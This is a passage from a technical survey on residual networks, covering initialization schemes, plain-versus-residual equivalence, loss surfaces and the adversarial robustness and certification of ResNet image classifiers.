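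| Pre-activation ResNet-50 | 5.37% | 4.80% | 26 | 17 |

All four networks learned faster with ReZero, so starting even closer to the identity helps when batch normalization already shrinks the branches. The effect on the final error was mixed, since ResNet-56 got worse and ResNet-110 improved by about the standard error of its baseline.

However, starting at the identity does not guarantee faster training. Another way to make a branch output zero at the start is to set the scale γ of its last batch normalization to zero. Bachlechner and colleagues found that with this initialization, ResNet-56 needed 39 epochs instead of 20 and ended with an error of 7.84%. Both networks start with branches that output zero, so how training moves away from the identity also matters.

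A year earlier, Zhang, Dauphin and Ma (2019) had approached the problem in *Fixup Initialization* through the size of the training steps. At the start of training, gradient steps on different branches change the network's output in much the same direction. The changes from L branches therefore add up, and each must be about 1/L of the total to keep the network stable.

The required scale follows from a branch that multiplies a number x by m factors, a₁ to aₘ. A gradient step with learning rate η on one factor changes the branch's output in proportion to

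η · (product of the other factors · x)²

To make this η/L when x is about 1, the product of the other m − 1 factors must be 1/√L. If they are all equal, each is

a = L^(−1/(2m − 2))

Fixup multiplies the usual initial weights in each branch by a scaling factor, except those of the last layer, which start at zero. The factor is 0.14 for ResNet-110, which has 54 two-layer branches, and would be 0.37 for 54 three-layer branches. The classification layer also starts at zero. To match the training speed of normalized networks, Fixup adds one learnable multiplier per branch and a few scalar biases.

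Zhang and colleagues used Fixup to train networks of up to 10,000 layers on CIFAR-10. After one epoch, these networks were as accurate as networks with batch normalization trained at the same learning rate, but training the deepest ones for longer would have taken too much computation. They trained ResNet-110 fully, and its error was 7.24% with Fixup, compared with 6.61% with batch normalization and 7.78% with a standard initialization and no normalization. The 7.78% result comes from other researchers, who needed more epochs to reach it. Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce that training even at a tenth of the usual learning rate.

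On ImageNet, ResNet-50 had an error of 31.5% with a standard initialization, 27.6% with Fixup and 23.6% with batch normalization. The Fixup network had a lower training error than the normalized one, so it was overfitting. Blending pairs of training images reduced the Fixup network's error to 24.0%. Fixup thus solves the optimization problem but needs extra regularization to make up for the missing normalization.

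Zhang and colleagues considered the scaling factor essential, but De and Smith found that in pre-activation ResNets either the scaling or the zero-initialized last layer was enough. Each makes the residual branch small at the start of training.

Batch normalization still has an advantage with large mini-batches. De and Smith compared the three methods on a pre-activation ResNet-50, with one ImageNet run at each learning rate they tried:

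| Method | 256 images per batch | 1,024 images | 4,096 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | 75.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Fixup | 74.8% | 74.6% | 73.0% |
| SkipInit with biases | 74.9% | 74.6% | 70.8% |

Large batches need high learning rates to finish in the same number of epochs, and batch normalization keeps training stable at higher rates. With small batches, the best learning rate is far below the highest stable rate, so the added stability doesn't help. De and Smith therefore reject the view that higher learning rates are the main reason for using batch normalization in ResNets.

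### A shortcut as a choice of initial weights

For simple enough networks, the shortcut turns out to be nothing more than a different starting point. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) proves this for blocks with one convolution, no batch normalization and a ReLU at the end. If we write the convolutions as matrices P and R, the plain and residual blocks compute

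y = ReLU(Px)

y = ReLU(x + Rx) = ReLU((I + R)x)

A plain block with weights P and a residual block with weights R are identical if P = I + R. We can convert a residual block into a plain one by adding 1 to the central weight that connects each channel to itself, and convert it back by subtracting 1. Both networks have the same number of weights and can compute the same functions.

The two networks also remain equal throughout training if they start from matching weights and use the same mini-batches and exact arithmetic. Since P and R differ only by a constant, the loss has the same gradient with respect to both, and each gradient step preserves the difference. The only adjustment needed is that weight decay must pull P towards the identity matrix instead of towards zero.

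Without these adjustments, the usual gap between plain and residual networks appears. On CIFAR-10, going from 20 to 44 layers raised the simplified plain network's error from 12.6% to 22.1%, but the residual network's only from 11.3% to 11.8%. The two architectures can represent the same functions, so the ten-point gap at 44 layers must come from the initial weights and the weight decay. In 32-layer networks, training changed the weights by much less than 1, so the plain and residual networks stayed near their own starting points, in separate regions of weight space.

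This equivalence does not extend to ordinary ResNets. Their residual branches have a ReLU between two convolutions, so adding the identity to either convolution does not give the same function. A plain block would need extra channels to carry x past the ReLU, and batch normalization complicates the conversion further. The simplified networks are also less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-20, which has an error of 8.75%, and according to the paper, the gap between their plain and residual versions is smaller than in full networks.

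The paper conjectures that residual networks generalize better because noise in their weights has less effect on the output. It measures this for a layer with weights A and input x as ‖Ax‖/(‖A‖·‖x‖), where a higher value means less effect, and finds higher values for the residual network in all but two layers. But it subtracts the identity from A only in the denominator, on the grounds that the noise should be proportional to the learned part of the weights, and this favours residual networks. The result concerns noise in the weights, so it does not show that residual networks are more robust to changes in the image.

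RepVGG, which Ding, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses a similar conversion in practice. During training, each 3×3 convolution has a 1×1 convolution and an identity shortcut beside it, each with its own batch normalization. After training, all three branches can merge into one 3×3 convolution, because the 1×1 convolution and the identity are special cases of a 3×3 convolution, and a convolution can absorb the fixed scale and shift of batch normalization. The result is a plain network like VGG, and the largest versions exceed 80% accuracy on ImageNet.

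RepVGG trains with shortcuts and merges them into the convolutions afterward, so it shows that a plain network can represent an accurate classifier, but not that it can learn one without shortcuts. The merging works only for shortcuts that skip a single convolution.

### The shape of the loss surface

*Identity Matters in Deep Learning* (Hardt and Ma, 2016) studied the loss surface (the loss as a function of all the weights) of residual networks without ReLUs. Gradient descent can stall at a critical point, where the gradient is zero. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary of the result, every critical point near zero weights is a global minimum.

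A network with two weights and no ReLU shows the idea. Suppose that it should multiply its input by t, where t is not zero. The plain and residual versions have the losses

½(w₁w₂ − t)²

½((1 + a₁)(1 + a₂) − t)²

The derivative of the first loss with respect to w₁ is (w₁w₂ − t)w₂, and the derivative with respect to w₂ has the same form. Both are zero when w₁ = w₂ = 0, although the loss there is not minimal. The residual network's loss surface has the same shape, but the corresponding point is a₁ = a₂ = −1, well away from the usual small initial weights, which gives the network a better starting point.

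Without ReLUs, any stack of layers is a linear function, so the theorem does not cover practical classifiers. Balduzzi and colleagues object that the theorem also does not explain why deep plain networks are harder to train. The example above partly answers this objection for linear networks. De and Smith note that deep linear networks are hard to train from random Gaussian weights, so ReLUs are not the only cause of the difficulty.

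Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, made the best-known pictures of the loss surface for real networks. They plotted the loss of ResNet-56 along two random directions from its trained weights. The plot resembles a smooth bowl when the network has shortcuts, but is jagged without them, with steep slopes and many separate dips.

These pictures are consistent with the difference in trainability, but they can mislead. ResNet-56 has about 0.85 million weights, so a plot along two directions leaves out almost all the ways they can change. Gradient descent does not follow random directions, so it may get around a barrier in the plot or meet one outside it. The plots are also centred on the end of training and show little of the region where training begins. In the simplified networks above, the plain and residual versions have the same loss surface,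 so different pictures would only show different parts of it.

### Training very deep plain networks

Several groups have tried to give plain networks a good starting point directly. For their "looks linear" initialization, Balduzzi and colleagues replace each ReLU with two, one for x and one for −x. The next layer starts with the weights W for the first and −W for the second:

W·ReLU(x) − W·ReLU(−x) = Wx

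The whole network is linear at first, so its gradients do not shatter. It becomes nonlinear once training changes the two sets of weights differently.

Balduzzi and colleagues tested "looks linear" networks on CIFAR-10 with up to 198 layers. An ordinary plain network got steadily worse with depth and ended below the 40% accuracy of a linear classifier, while the "looks linear" network did about as well as a ResNet. Doubling the ReLUs doubles the number of channels, so they used fewer filters to keep the number of weights equal. All the networks were very thin, with 8 to 64 filters per layer, and the aim was not high accuracy. The "looks linear" network also had orthogonal initial weights, unlike the networks it was compared with, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of linearity.

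An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length. A product of many such matrices is also orthogonal, so it neither shrinks nor stretches a signal in any direction. Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, used this property to train plain convolutional networks with 10,000 layers. They put a random orthogonal matrix at the centre of each 3×3 filter grid and zeros everywhere else. They used tanh as the activation function because it is almost linear for small inputs. ReLU would not work here because it sets the signal in some directions to zero.

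The starting point resembles that of a residual network, except that each layer approximates a rotation instead of the identity. The number of epochs needed for training did not depend on depth. On CIFAR-10, the 10,000-layer network reached 82% test accuracy. To save computation, it shrank the images to 8×8 positions in its first layers, which limits accuracy. A 50-layer network without this early shrinking reached 89.9%, about as good as the best tanh network Xiao and colleagues found. ResNet-110 had already reached 93.6% in 2015.

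When Xiao and colleagues spread the orthogonal weights over the whole 3×3 grid, networks with thousands of layers still fitted the training images perfectly, but their test accuracy fell with depth. It dropped to about 70% at 2,048 layers, and the deepest network was barely better than a fully connected one. Their theory attributes this to a loss of spatial detail, because only signals that are uniform across the image persist through many such layers. Concentrating the weights at the centre of the grid prevents the loss.

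Even with the better initialization, test accuracy stopped improving somewhere between tens and hundreds of layers. Xiao and colleagues concluded that shortcuts and batch normalization probably not only make training possible but also give the network a better class of functions to learn from. This conflicts with a purely optimization-based account. However, their networks also lacked ReLUs and standard techniques such as lowering the learning rate during training, so the missing shortcuts may not explain the whole gap in accuracy.

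In *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers*, Martens, Ballard and colleagues (2021) aimed to match the training speed of ResNets on ImageNet. Their method, deep kernel shaping, controls how similar the network's outputs are for different inputs at the start of training. They measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two output vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

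In a wide plain ReLU network with standard random weights, two perpendicular inputs have a cosine of 1/π, or 0.32, after one layer. Repeating the calculation gives about 0.87 after ten layers. Deep in the network, all images look nearly the same, and training has to separate them again. Batch normalization prevents this collapse but can cause the opposite problem. Martens and colleagues review an analysis by Yang and colleagues which found that the distances between outputs then approach a constant, so similar images are no longer closer together than different ones.

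Deep kernel shaping avoids both extremes by shifting and scaling the input and output of each activation function, by amounts that depend on the network's depth and structure. The network can still represent the same functions. With ordinary gradient descent, networks with shortcuts but no normalization then trained about as fast as standard ResNets. Without shortcuts, the method needed K-FAC, an optimizer that uses an estimate of the loss surface's curvature to choose each step. K-FAC was not enough without deep kernel shaping, even when combined with the initializations of Balduzzi and Xiao. The "looks linear" networks were also difficult to optimize in these experiments, possibly because small changes to the mirrored weights can make the network strongly nonlinear.

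Networks trained with deep kernel shaping matched ResNets in training speed but not in test accuracy. Martens and colleagues describe the gap as small, but *Deep Learning without Shortcuts* (Zhang, Botev and Martens, 2022) reports that these networks overfit significantly more than ResNets on ImageNet. It also reports that the method is not fully compatible with ReLUs.

Their method tailors the shape of the rectifier to the network and adds almost no computation. They report that plain networks without normalization then come close to the validation accuracy of ResNets of the same width and depth, and that accuracy no longer falls as layers are added. If this holds generally, shortcuts are not essential for either training or accuracy at these depths. Shortcuts are still simpler, because a ResNet with batch normalization trains well with ordinary ReLUs and gradient descent.

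## How a small input change grows through residual blocks

To train a deep network, gradients have to survive the way back through all its layers. The same matrices determine what happens to a small change in the image on its way forward. If Jₖ is again the Jacobian of layer k, adding a small perturbation d to the image changes the network's output by approximately

J_N · … · J₂ · J₁ · d

The Jacobian of a stack of residual blocks is a product of factors I + Jₖ, where Jₖ is the Jacobian of the kth residual branch. The additive gradient formula comes from the same product. If the product is close to zero, small perturbations have little effect, but almost no training signal reaches the early layers. Skip connections keep the product away from zero, which helps gradient descent but could also help an attacker change the output with a small perturbation.

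### How far a block can stretch a distance

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number K for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs. For a chain of layers, the product of their constants is an upper bound on the constant of the whole chain.

Take two inputs x and x′ of a residual block, at a distance r from each other, and suppose that the residual branch F has a Lipschitz constant c below 1. The outputs differ by

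(x − x′) + (F(x) − F(x′))

The first bracket has length r and the second has length at most cr. If the two point the same way, the distance grows to at most (1 + c)r. If they point in opposite directions, it shrinks to no less than (1 − c)r. Over several blocks these factors multiply:

| Network | Smallest possible factor | Largest possible factor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 residual blocks, c = 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.59 |
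| 10 plain layers, constant 0.9 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 10 plain layers, constant 1.1 | 0 | 2.59 |
| 54 residual blocks, c = 0.1 | 0.003 | 172 |
| 54 plain layers, constant 0.9 | 0 | 0.003 |

A residual block with c below 1 cannot erase a difference entirely, whereas a plain layer can, for example when ReLU sets two different values to zero. This keeps different images apart, which helps later layers classify them, but it also prevents the block from filtering out a perturbation completely. The lower bound applies only to pre-activation blocks. In the original block, the ReLU after the addition can still erase differences, although it never increases them.

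The gradient would vanish in the plain network with a constant of 0.9, even though that network looks safer. To train well, a plain network needs layers that preserve the signal in at least some directions, so their constants must be around 1 or higher. With a constant of 1.1, the plain network has the same upper bound as the residual network.

### Why the bounds do not settle which network is easier to fool

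The upper bound of 172 is reached only if every branch pushes the two signals apart in the direction they already differ in. If each branch instead adds a difference at right angles to the existing one, the distance grows by a factor of √(1 + c²) per block. With c = 0.1, that is only 31% over 54 blocks.

For plain layers, the product of the Lipschitz constants can also be far above the true constant of the layers combined. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the product gives a bound of 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

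Even an exact Lipschitz constant K would not be enough to determine a network's robustness, because an attack succeeds only if it moves the image across a decision boundary. If a classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of a single output f(x), no perturbation with a norm below |f(x)|/K can change its decision. A network with K = 2 and an output of 1 is therefore safe up to a distance of 0.5, while one with K = 20 and an output of 30 is safe up to 1.5, although its constant is ten times as large. Multiplying all the logits by ten also multiplies the Lipschitz constant by ten, without changing any decision.

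### The first-order estimate

For a particular image, the gradient is a better guide than a bound over all possible images. To first order, the most damaging perturbation within a max-norm limit of ε is the one from the fast gradient sign method, and it raises the loss by about

ε · (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

where the gᵢ are the entries of the gradient. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, a limit of 8/255 and gradient entries that all have a size of 0.01, the estimated rise is 0.96. If the signs of the changes were random instead, the typical effect would be only 0.017.

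Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, tested how much of a network's actual vulnerability this estimate explains. They trained six-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of adversarial training and gradient penalties, then attacked them with PGD at a limit of 0.5% of the pixel range. Networks with the same average gradient size were almost equally vulnerable, regardless of the training method. The commonly used limit of 8/255 is six times as large, so the curvature of the loss could matter more there.

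They also showed that vulnerability grows as the square root of the number of inputs n, not in proportion to n as Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted. Standard initialization gives each first-layer weight a variance proportional to 1/n, to keep the signal at a constant size. A typical gradient entry therefore shrinks as 1/√n, and the sum of the n entries' absolute values grows as √n. Going from a 32×32 image to a 224×224 one multiplies n by 49 but the vulnerability by only 7.

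To check this after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images up to 256×256 by copying pixels and trained a similar network for each size. The gradients and the vulnerability grew roughly with √n, while accuracy on unaltered images stayed the same. Strong adversarial training removed the dependence on image size but somewhat reduced accuracy.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that, at the start of training, the size of the gradient hardly depends on how the layers connect. Their theorem does not yet cover residual networks, because the proof assumes that all weights are random with mean zero and a skip connection amounts to a fixed weight of one. They nevertheless expect the same principles to apply to residual networks.

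Calculations by Balduzzi and colleagues and by De and Smith suggest that the variances of the gradient and of the signal grow with depth at the same rate in an untrained residual network, with or without batch normalization on the branch. An untrained residual network is therefore about as sensitive to a small input change, relative to the size of its output, as an untrained plain one, so any large difference in vulnerability must arise during training.

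The length of training also affects robustness. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that after the training loss had reached its minimum, test accuracy could still improve while robustness got much worse. Gradients grew on the test images even as they shrank on the training images. A difference in robustness between two architectures could therefore be due to when each stopped training.

### Width, depth and initialization

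*Robustness in deep learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) studies how a network's sensitivity depends on its shape. The researchers draw a random perturbation from a Euclidean ball around the image and calculate, to first order, how much it changes the output on average. Their bounds cover plain fully connected ReLU networks whose weights barely change during training, which is typical of very wide networks.

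With He initialization, the standard choice for ReLU networks, the weights have variance 2/m for layers of m units. For L layers, n inputs and q outputs, the average change divided by the size of the ball is then, up to a constant factor, at most

√(L³m/n) · e^(−m/L³) + √(q/n)

The first term rises with the width m until m = L³/2, where L is the depth, and then falls. For a ten-layer network on the MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels and ten classes, the formula gives about 4.6 for 16 units per layer, 15.4 for 500 and 0.11 for 16,384. Extra width therefore makes the network more sensitive at first and less sensitive later. Extra depth makes a narrow network more sensitive but has almost no effect on a very wide one.

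LeCun initialization, an older scheme, sets the variance of the weights to 1/m, half that of He initialization. This multiplies the bound by (√2/2)^(L−2), or 1/16 for ten layers, so depth appears to make the network more robust. Zhu and colleagues tested networks with 2 to 10 layers on MNIST and found that, as predicted, sensitivity rose with depth under He initialization and fell under LeCun initialization.

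The benefit of LeCun initialization is limited because each ReLU layer shrinks the signal by a factor of √2/2 along with the perturbation. At the start of training, the perturbation is therefore no smaller relative to the signal than before. Zhu and colleagues point out that the loss of signal also makes deep networks with this initialization hard to train.

These results do not carry over directly to ResNets, because the networks in the theorem have no skip connections and random perturbations do far less damage than adversarial ones. They do show that adding layers has no fixed effect on sensitivity, so a deeper network is not necessarily easier to fool.

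### Residual blocks as steps of a differential equation

Another way to study the growth of perturbations is to treat depth as time. A differential equation dx/dt = f(x, t) gives the speed and direction in which x moves at each moment. The explicit Euler method approximates the path by taking steps of size h:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + h·f(xₖ, tₖ)

A pre-activation residual block is one step of Euler's method, x_{n+1} = x_n + h f(x_n), with h = 1 and the residual branch in place of f. Numerical analysts have long studied when errors in this method grow, and a small change to the image is equivalent to an error in the starting point.

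The implicit Euler method evaluates f at the end of the step instead of the beginning:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + h·f(xₖ₊₁, tₖ₊₁)

The unknown xₖ₊₁ appears on both sides, so each step requires solving an equation. For dx/dt = λx, an explicit step multiplies an error by 1 + hλ and an implicit step multiplies it by 1/(1 − hλ). An initial error of 1 has the following size after ten units of time:

| Method | dx/dt = −2.3x | dx/dt = 0.5x |
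|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 148 |
| Explicit Euler, h = 1 | 13.8 | 58 |
| Explicit Euler, h = 0.1 | 4 × 10⁻¹² | 132 |
| Implicit Euler, h = 1 | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,024 |

In the first equation, errors should die out, but explicit steps of size 1 overshoot zero by more each time. Smaller steps or an implicit method fix this. *IM-BERT* (2025), which applies implicit steps to the language model BERT, cites the implicit method's stability at any step size as a reason to expect robustness. That guarantee holds for equations that damp errors. In the second equation, errors grow by themselves, and the implicit method makes them grow faster. A classifier probably has to stretch some directions to separate similar images of different classes, so numerical stability alone cannot make it robust.

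### Smaller steps

The simplest defence based on this view is to multiply every residual branch by a step factor h below 1. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Robust ResNet*, prove that if a perturbation of size ε changes the output of each of D branches by at most W, the final features change by at most

ε + hDW

Reducing h from 1 to 0.1 cuts the second term to a tenth if W stays the same. The network could offset this by learning larger weights, but in one layer of a 218-layer ResNet, the weights were smaller with h = 0.1, with an average size of about 4 instead of 50 to 100.

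On CIFAR-10, the best scaling factor h was near 0.1 for ResNets with 110 and 218 layers, while a 20-layer network did well with any h from 0.1 to 2. The best value for 110 layers is close to 1/√54 ≈ 0.14, the starting value in one version of SkipInit, so part of the benefit is probably easier training. With h = 0.001, accuracy fell because the blocks hardly transformed their input.

Zhang and colleagues tested robustness by adding random noise to the training images and measuring accuracy on clean test images. The network with h = 0.1 did better at every noise level. This shows that the network learns well from noisy data, but not that it withstands an attack. *Towards Natural Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that ResNets with h between 0.1 and 0.001 had no obvious robustness to adversarial examples. With h around 10⁻⁸, the networks were difficult to train and classified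 even clean images badly.

The shortcut can also have a damping factor. *Interpolation between Residual and Non-Residual Networks* (2020) adds a damping term to the differential equation, which gives a family of networks with ResNets at one end and plain convolutional networks at the other. If the equation is dx/dt = −λx + f and f stays constant during a step of length 1, the solution is

e^(−λ)·x + ((1 − e^(−λ))/λ)·f

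With λ = 0 the damped block is an ordinary residual block, and as λ grows the shortcut's output shrinks toward zero. The paper reports substantially better accuracy than ResNet under random noise and adversarial attacks. But damping also weakens the gradient's direct path. At λ = 0.69 the shortcut halves its input, and in He and colleagues' experiments, 110-layer networks with half-scaled shortcuts trained badly or not at all.

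### Implicit Euler skip connections

*Implicit Euler Skip Connections* (Li, He and Lin, 2020) starts from the condition under which an ordinary residual block does not amplify any small perturbation. If A is the Jacobian of the branch, I + A must not lengthen any vector. For an implicit block to meet the same condition, I − A must not shorten any vector.

The implicit condition is easier to satisfy. If I + A stretches no vector v, then ‖v + Av‖² ≤ ‖v‖², and multiplying out gives 2v·Av ≤ −‖Av‖². It follows that

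‖v − Av‖² = ‖v‖² − 2v·Av + ‖Av‖² ≥ ‖v‖²

Every matrix A that makes the ordinary block safe therefore makes the implicit block safe too. Li and colleagues conclude that implicit networks are at least as likely to be stable as ordinary ones if the branch Jacobians of both have the same distribution. Trained networks may not meet this condition, so the theorem does not guarantee an advantage in practice.

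Their block approximates the implicit step as follows:

1. It computes the usual output, z = x + F(x).
2. It measures how far z is from solving the implicit equation, using the squared error ‖z − x − F(z)‖².
3. It moves z a small step down the gradient of this error, and may repeat the correction several times.

Training with K corrections takes about K + 1 times as long as training without them. Li and colleagues compared ordinary and implicit networks after adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using one correction per block and a max-norm perturbation limit of 8/255. They trained the WideResNet, a ResNet with many more channels, with TRADES, an adversarial training method that balances accuracy on clean images against consistent predictions under attack.

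| Network | Attack | Ordinary skips | Implicit skips |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | PGD, 20 steps | 39.89% | 40.91% |
| ResNet-34 | PGD, 20 steps | 42.67% | 43.89% |
| ResNet-50 | PGD, 20 steps | 44.07% | 45.31% |
| WideResNet-34 | PGD, 20 steps | 55.50% | 58.06% |
| WideResNet-34 | PGD, 100 steps | 53.95% | 57.01% |

The gains were consistent but small, and accuracy on clean images did not fall. Without adversarial training, ResNet-50 gained only 0.8 points, even though the attack could change each pixel value by at most one level out of 255.

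Extra computation does not seem to explain the improvement. Li and colleagues also built a 58-layer network that reuses weights across neighbouring blocks, so it is deeper than ResNet-34 but has no more layers with their own weights. Under a form of adversarial training that takes less computation, robust accuracy was 36.06% for this network, 35.97% for ResNet-34 and 37.13% for the implicit version.

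### Gains from obscured gradients

Some much larger gains in robustness from using differential equations depended on which attack was used. In *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020) designed a block that follows a differential equation continuously, with a numerical solver choosing the steps. Without its nonlinearity, the block would only rotate its input, which preserves all distances.

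In one experiment, this block replaced the first layer of a ResNet, which was then trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The network reached 91.57% accuracy on clean images and 62.35% under a 20-step PGD attack with a max-norm limit of 0.031. A comparable ResNet trained with TRADES, an adversarial training method, reached 76.29% and 45.24%. The new network appeared more robust than the adversarially trained one, even though its training included no adversarial examples.

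Huang and colleagues then traced the result to the solver. Solvers that adapt their step size to each input can mask the gradient when their error tolerance is high, and PGD then follows a poor direction. The masking did not stop the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a more reliable gradient, or SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the network's outputs alone. Huang and colleagues concluded that the robustness of such networks comes mainly from masked gradients.

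The solution curves of a differential equation can move very far apart without crossing, as those of dx/dt = 0.5x do. This casts doubt on the claim in *On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* that neural ODEs are intrinsically robust because their solution curves never cross. In one dimension, a curve that starts between two others does have to stay between them, but those two can still move apart.

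The implicit skip connections of Li and colleagues use a fixed number of corrections, so adaptive steps cannot explain their gains. However, all the attacks in their experiments use gradients. Their version of the Carlini–Wagner attack was weaker than PGD, leaving the ordinary WideResNet with 61.62% accuracy compared with 55.50% under PGD, so it cannot rule out that PGD missed some successful perturbations. The gains of one to three points are plausible, but confirming them would require AutoAttack or a similar test.

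### What a certificate states

A certificate avoids this problem because it does not depend on any particular attack. It proves that no perturbation up to a stated size, measured in a stated norm, changes the network's prediction for a given image. The prediction can still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that have both a correct prediction and a certificate.

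An image without a certificate may still be robust, because the proof method may be too crude to show it. True robust accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under attack.

One way to certify an image is to send a whole set of images through the network at once. The simplest set is a box, which gives each value a lower and an upper limit. Each layer computes limits for its outputs from the limits of its inputs. If the correct class has the highest logit everywhere in the final set, the image is certified.

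Boxes are especially loose across skip connections because they treat x and the branch's output as independent. Suppose that x lies between −1 and 1 and that the branch computes −0.5x. The block's true output is 0.5x, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding the ranges of x and the branch's output gives a box from −1.5 to 1.5. After ten such blocks, the box runs from about −58 to 58, while the true output lies between about −0.001 and 0.001.

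Mirman, Singh and Vechev (2020), in *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks*, also use zonotopes, sets that can record such dependencies. If x = e, with e between −1 and 1, the branch gives −0.5e and the sum is exactly 0.5e. Tracking every dependency would take too much memory, so they add "abstract layers", which specify where to start or stop tracking without affecting the network's normal output.

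During training, they combine the loss on single images with the worst loss over a box, and increase the size of the box gradually. On CIFAR-10 with a max-norm limit of 8/255, they obtained these results:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-Tiny, 12 layers | 40.2% | 23.2% |
| SkipNet-18, four skip connections | 28.4% | 21.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 32.3% | 22.3% |
| ResNet-Large | 38.1% | 3.0% |

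The guarantee comes with much lower accuracy on clean images. Mądry and colleagues' network, adversarially trained for the same limit, classified more than twice as many of them correctly. The certificates were fairly tight, though. A 20-step attack left the SkipNet-18 in the table with 23.8% accuracy, so its true robust accuracy is between 21.2% and 23.8%.

Mirman and colleagues found that networks with more skip connections needed fewer abstract layers. They hypothesize that such a network first learns a small, provably robust network along its short paths, then uses its other layers where they do little harm to the proof. ResNet-Large has a longer shortest path and low certified accuracy, which fits this hypothesis. But it was also trained with a different method and for only 100 epochs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of path length.

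Later box-based training methods have improved the results. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists 52.0% clean and 35.3% certified accuracy for one of them, SABR, at the same limit.

### Residual layers that cannot stretch distances

Instead of proving something about a finished network, we can build every layer with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The whole network then has a constant of at most 1, and the gap between its two highest logits gives a certificate directly. In the Euclidean norm, a perturbation of size r can change the difference between two logits by at most √2·r. The prediction is therefore safe for every perturbation smaller than

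(highest logit − second-highest logit)/√2

A gap of 0.4 guarantees a radius of 0.28, or 72/255. Brau, Piras and colleagues point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) that computing such a certificate takes only one ordinary forward pass.

An unrestricted residual block can have a constant above 1 even with a small branch, since the bound is 1 + c. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, review several designs that solve this. One of them, the CPL layer, computes

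y = x − 2Aᵀ·ReLU(Ax)/‖A‖²

where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix A stretches a vector. Its Jacobian is I − 2AᵀDA/‖A‖², where D is a diagonal matrix with a one for each active ReLU and a zero for each inactive one. The matrix AᵀDA/‖A‖² is symmetric and has eigenvalues between 0 and 1, so the eigenvalues of the Jacobian lie between −1 and 1. The layer therefore never stretches a distance.

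The branch in this layer can have a Lipschitz constant as high as 2, so the general bound would allow the block a constant of 3. The block still has a constant of 1 because the branch always subtracts along directions already present in the input. When the input is a single number x and A = 1, the layer computes −|x|, which has the same absolute value as x.

A constant of at most 1 is not enough for useful certificates, because layers that shrink everything would satisfy it and leave tiny gaps between the logits. The best designs use orthogonal or nearly orthogonal layers, which preserve distances. A block reflector, for example, is an orthogonal matrix that subtracts twice a projection of x from x itself, so it also has the form of a shortcut plus a branch. The 2025 paper on block reflectors reports these results for its BRONet-L on CIFAR-10, where it classified 81.6% of clean images correctly:

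| Euclidean radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| 36/255 | 70.6% |
| 72/255 | 57.2% |
| 108/255 | 42.5% |

These figures are much higher than the 35.3% for SABR, but they are for far smaller perturbations. A max-norm limit of 8/255 allows perturbations with a Euclidean norm about four times the largest radius in the table. BRONet-L kept only 21.0% accuracy under a max-norm attack with that limit.

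Before 2026, most Lipschitz networks were small VGG-style designs with at most 32 million weights, and larger ones brought little improvement. Hu and colleagues argue that the computation needed to keep layers orthogonal was a major obstacle. Their network, LipNeXt, updates its matrices directly within the set of orthogonal matrices and replaces convolutions with shifts of the feature maps, which also preserve distances. They report the best certified accuracy so far on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. On ImageNet, they scaled LipNeXt to between one and two billion weights and improved on earlier Lipschitz networks by up to 8% at a Euclidean radius of 1.

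Randomized smoothing can build a certified classifier from an ordinary ResNet. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes it as the other leading method for Euclidean perturbations. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image and chooses the class that the network predicts most often. A small perturbation shifts the distribution of noisy images only slightly, so it cannot change a clear majority. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies this method to a ResNet-50 trained on noisy ImageNet images. The certificate relies on a finite sample of noisy copies, so it holds with high probability rather than certainty. It covers the smoothed classifier but not the ResNet-50 on its own.

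## Attacks on single images: residual and plain networks compared

The direct way to test whether residual networks are easier to fool than plain ones is to attack trained networks and measure how many images they still classify correctly, or how much each image must change before it is misclassified. Lipschitz bounds and the analogy with differential equations do not settle the question. Without a defence, both kinds of network fail under tiny changes. They fail to different degrees, but it is hard to tell whether skip connections cause the difference.

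### What a fair comparison requires

In a matched comparison, the plain and residual networks have the same depth, width, normalization and training, and differ only in their skip connections. They should also classify unaltered images equally well. Robust accuracy normally counts an image as a failure if the network misclassifies it even without an attack, which lowers the less accurate network's score. Excluding each network's misclassified images removes this disadvantage but favours the less accurate network, because the more accurate one is then tested on more of the difficult images. Using only images that both networks classify correctly avoids both problems.

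The attack must also be strong enough to rule out gradient masking, especially in deep plain networks.

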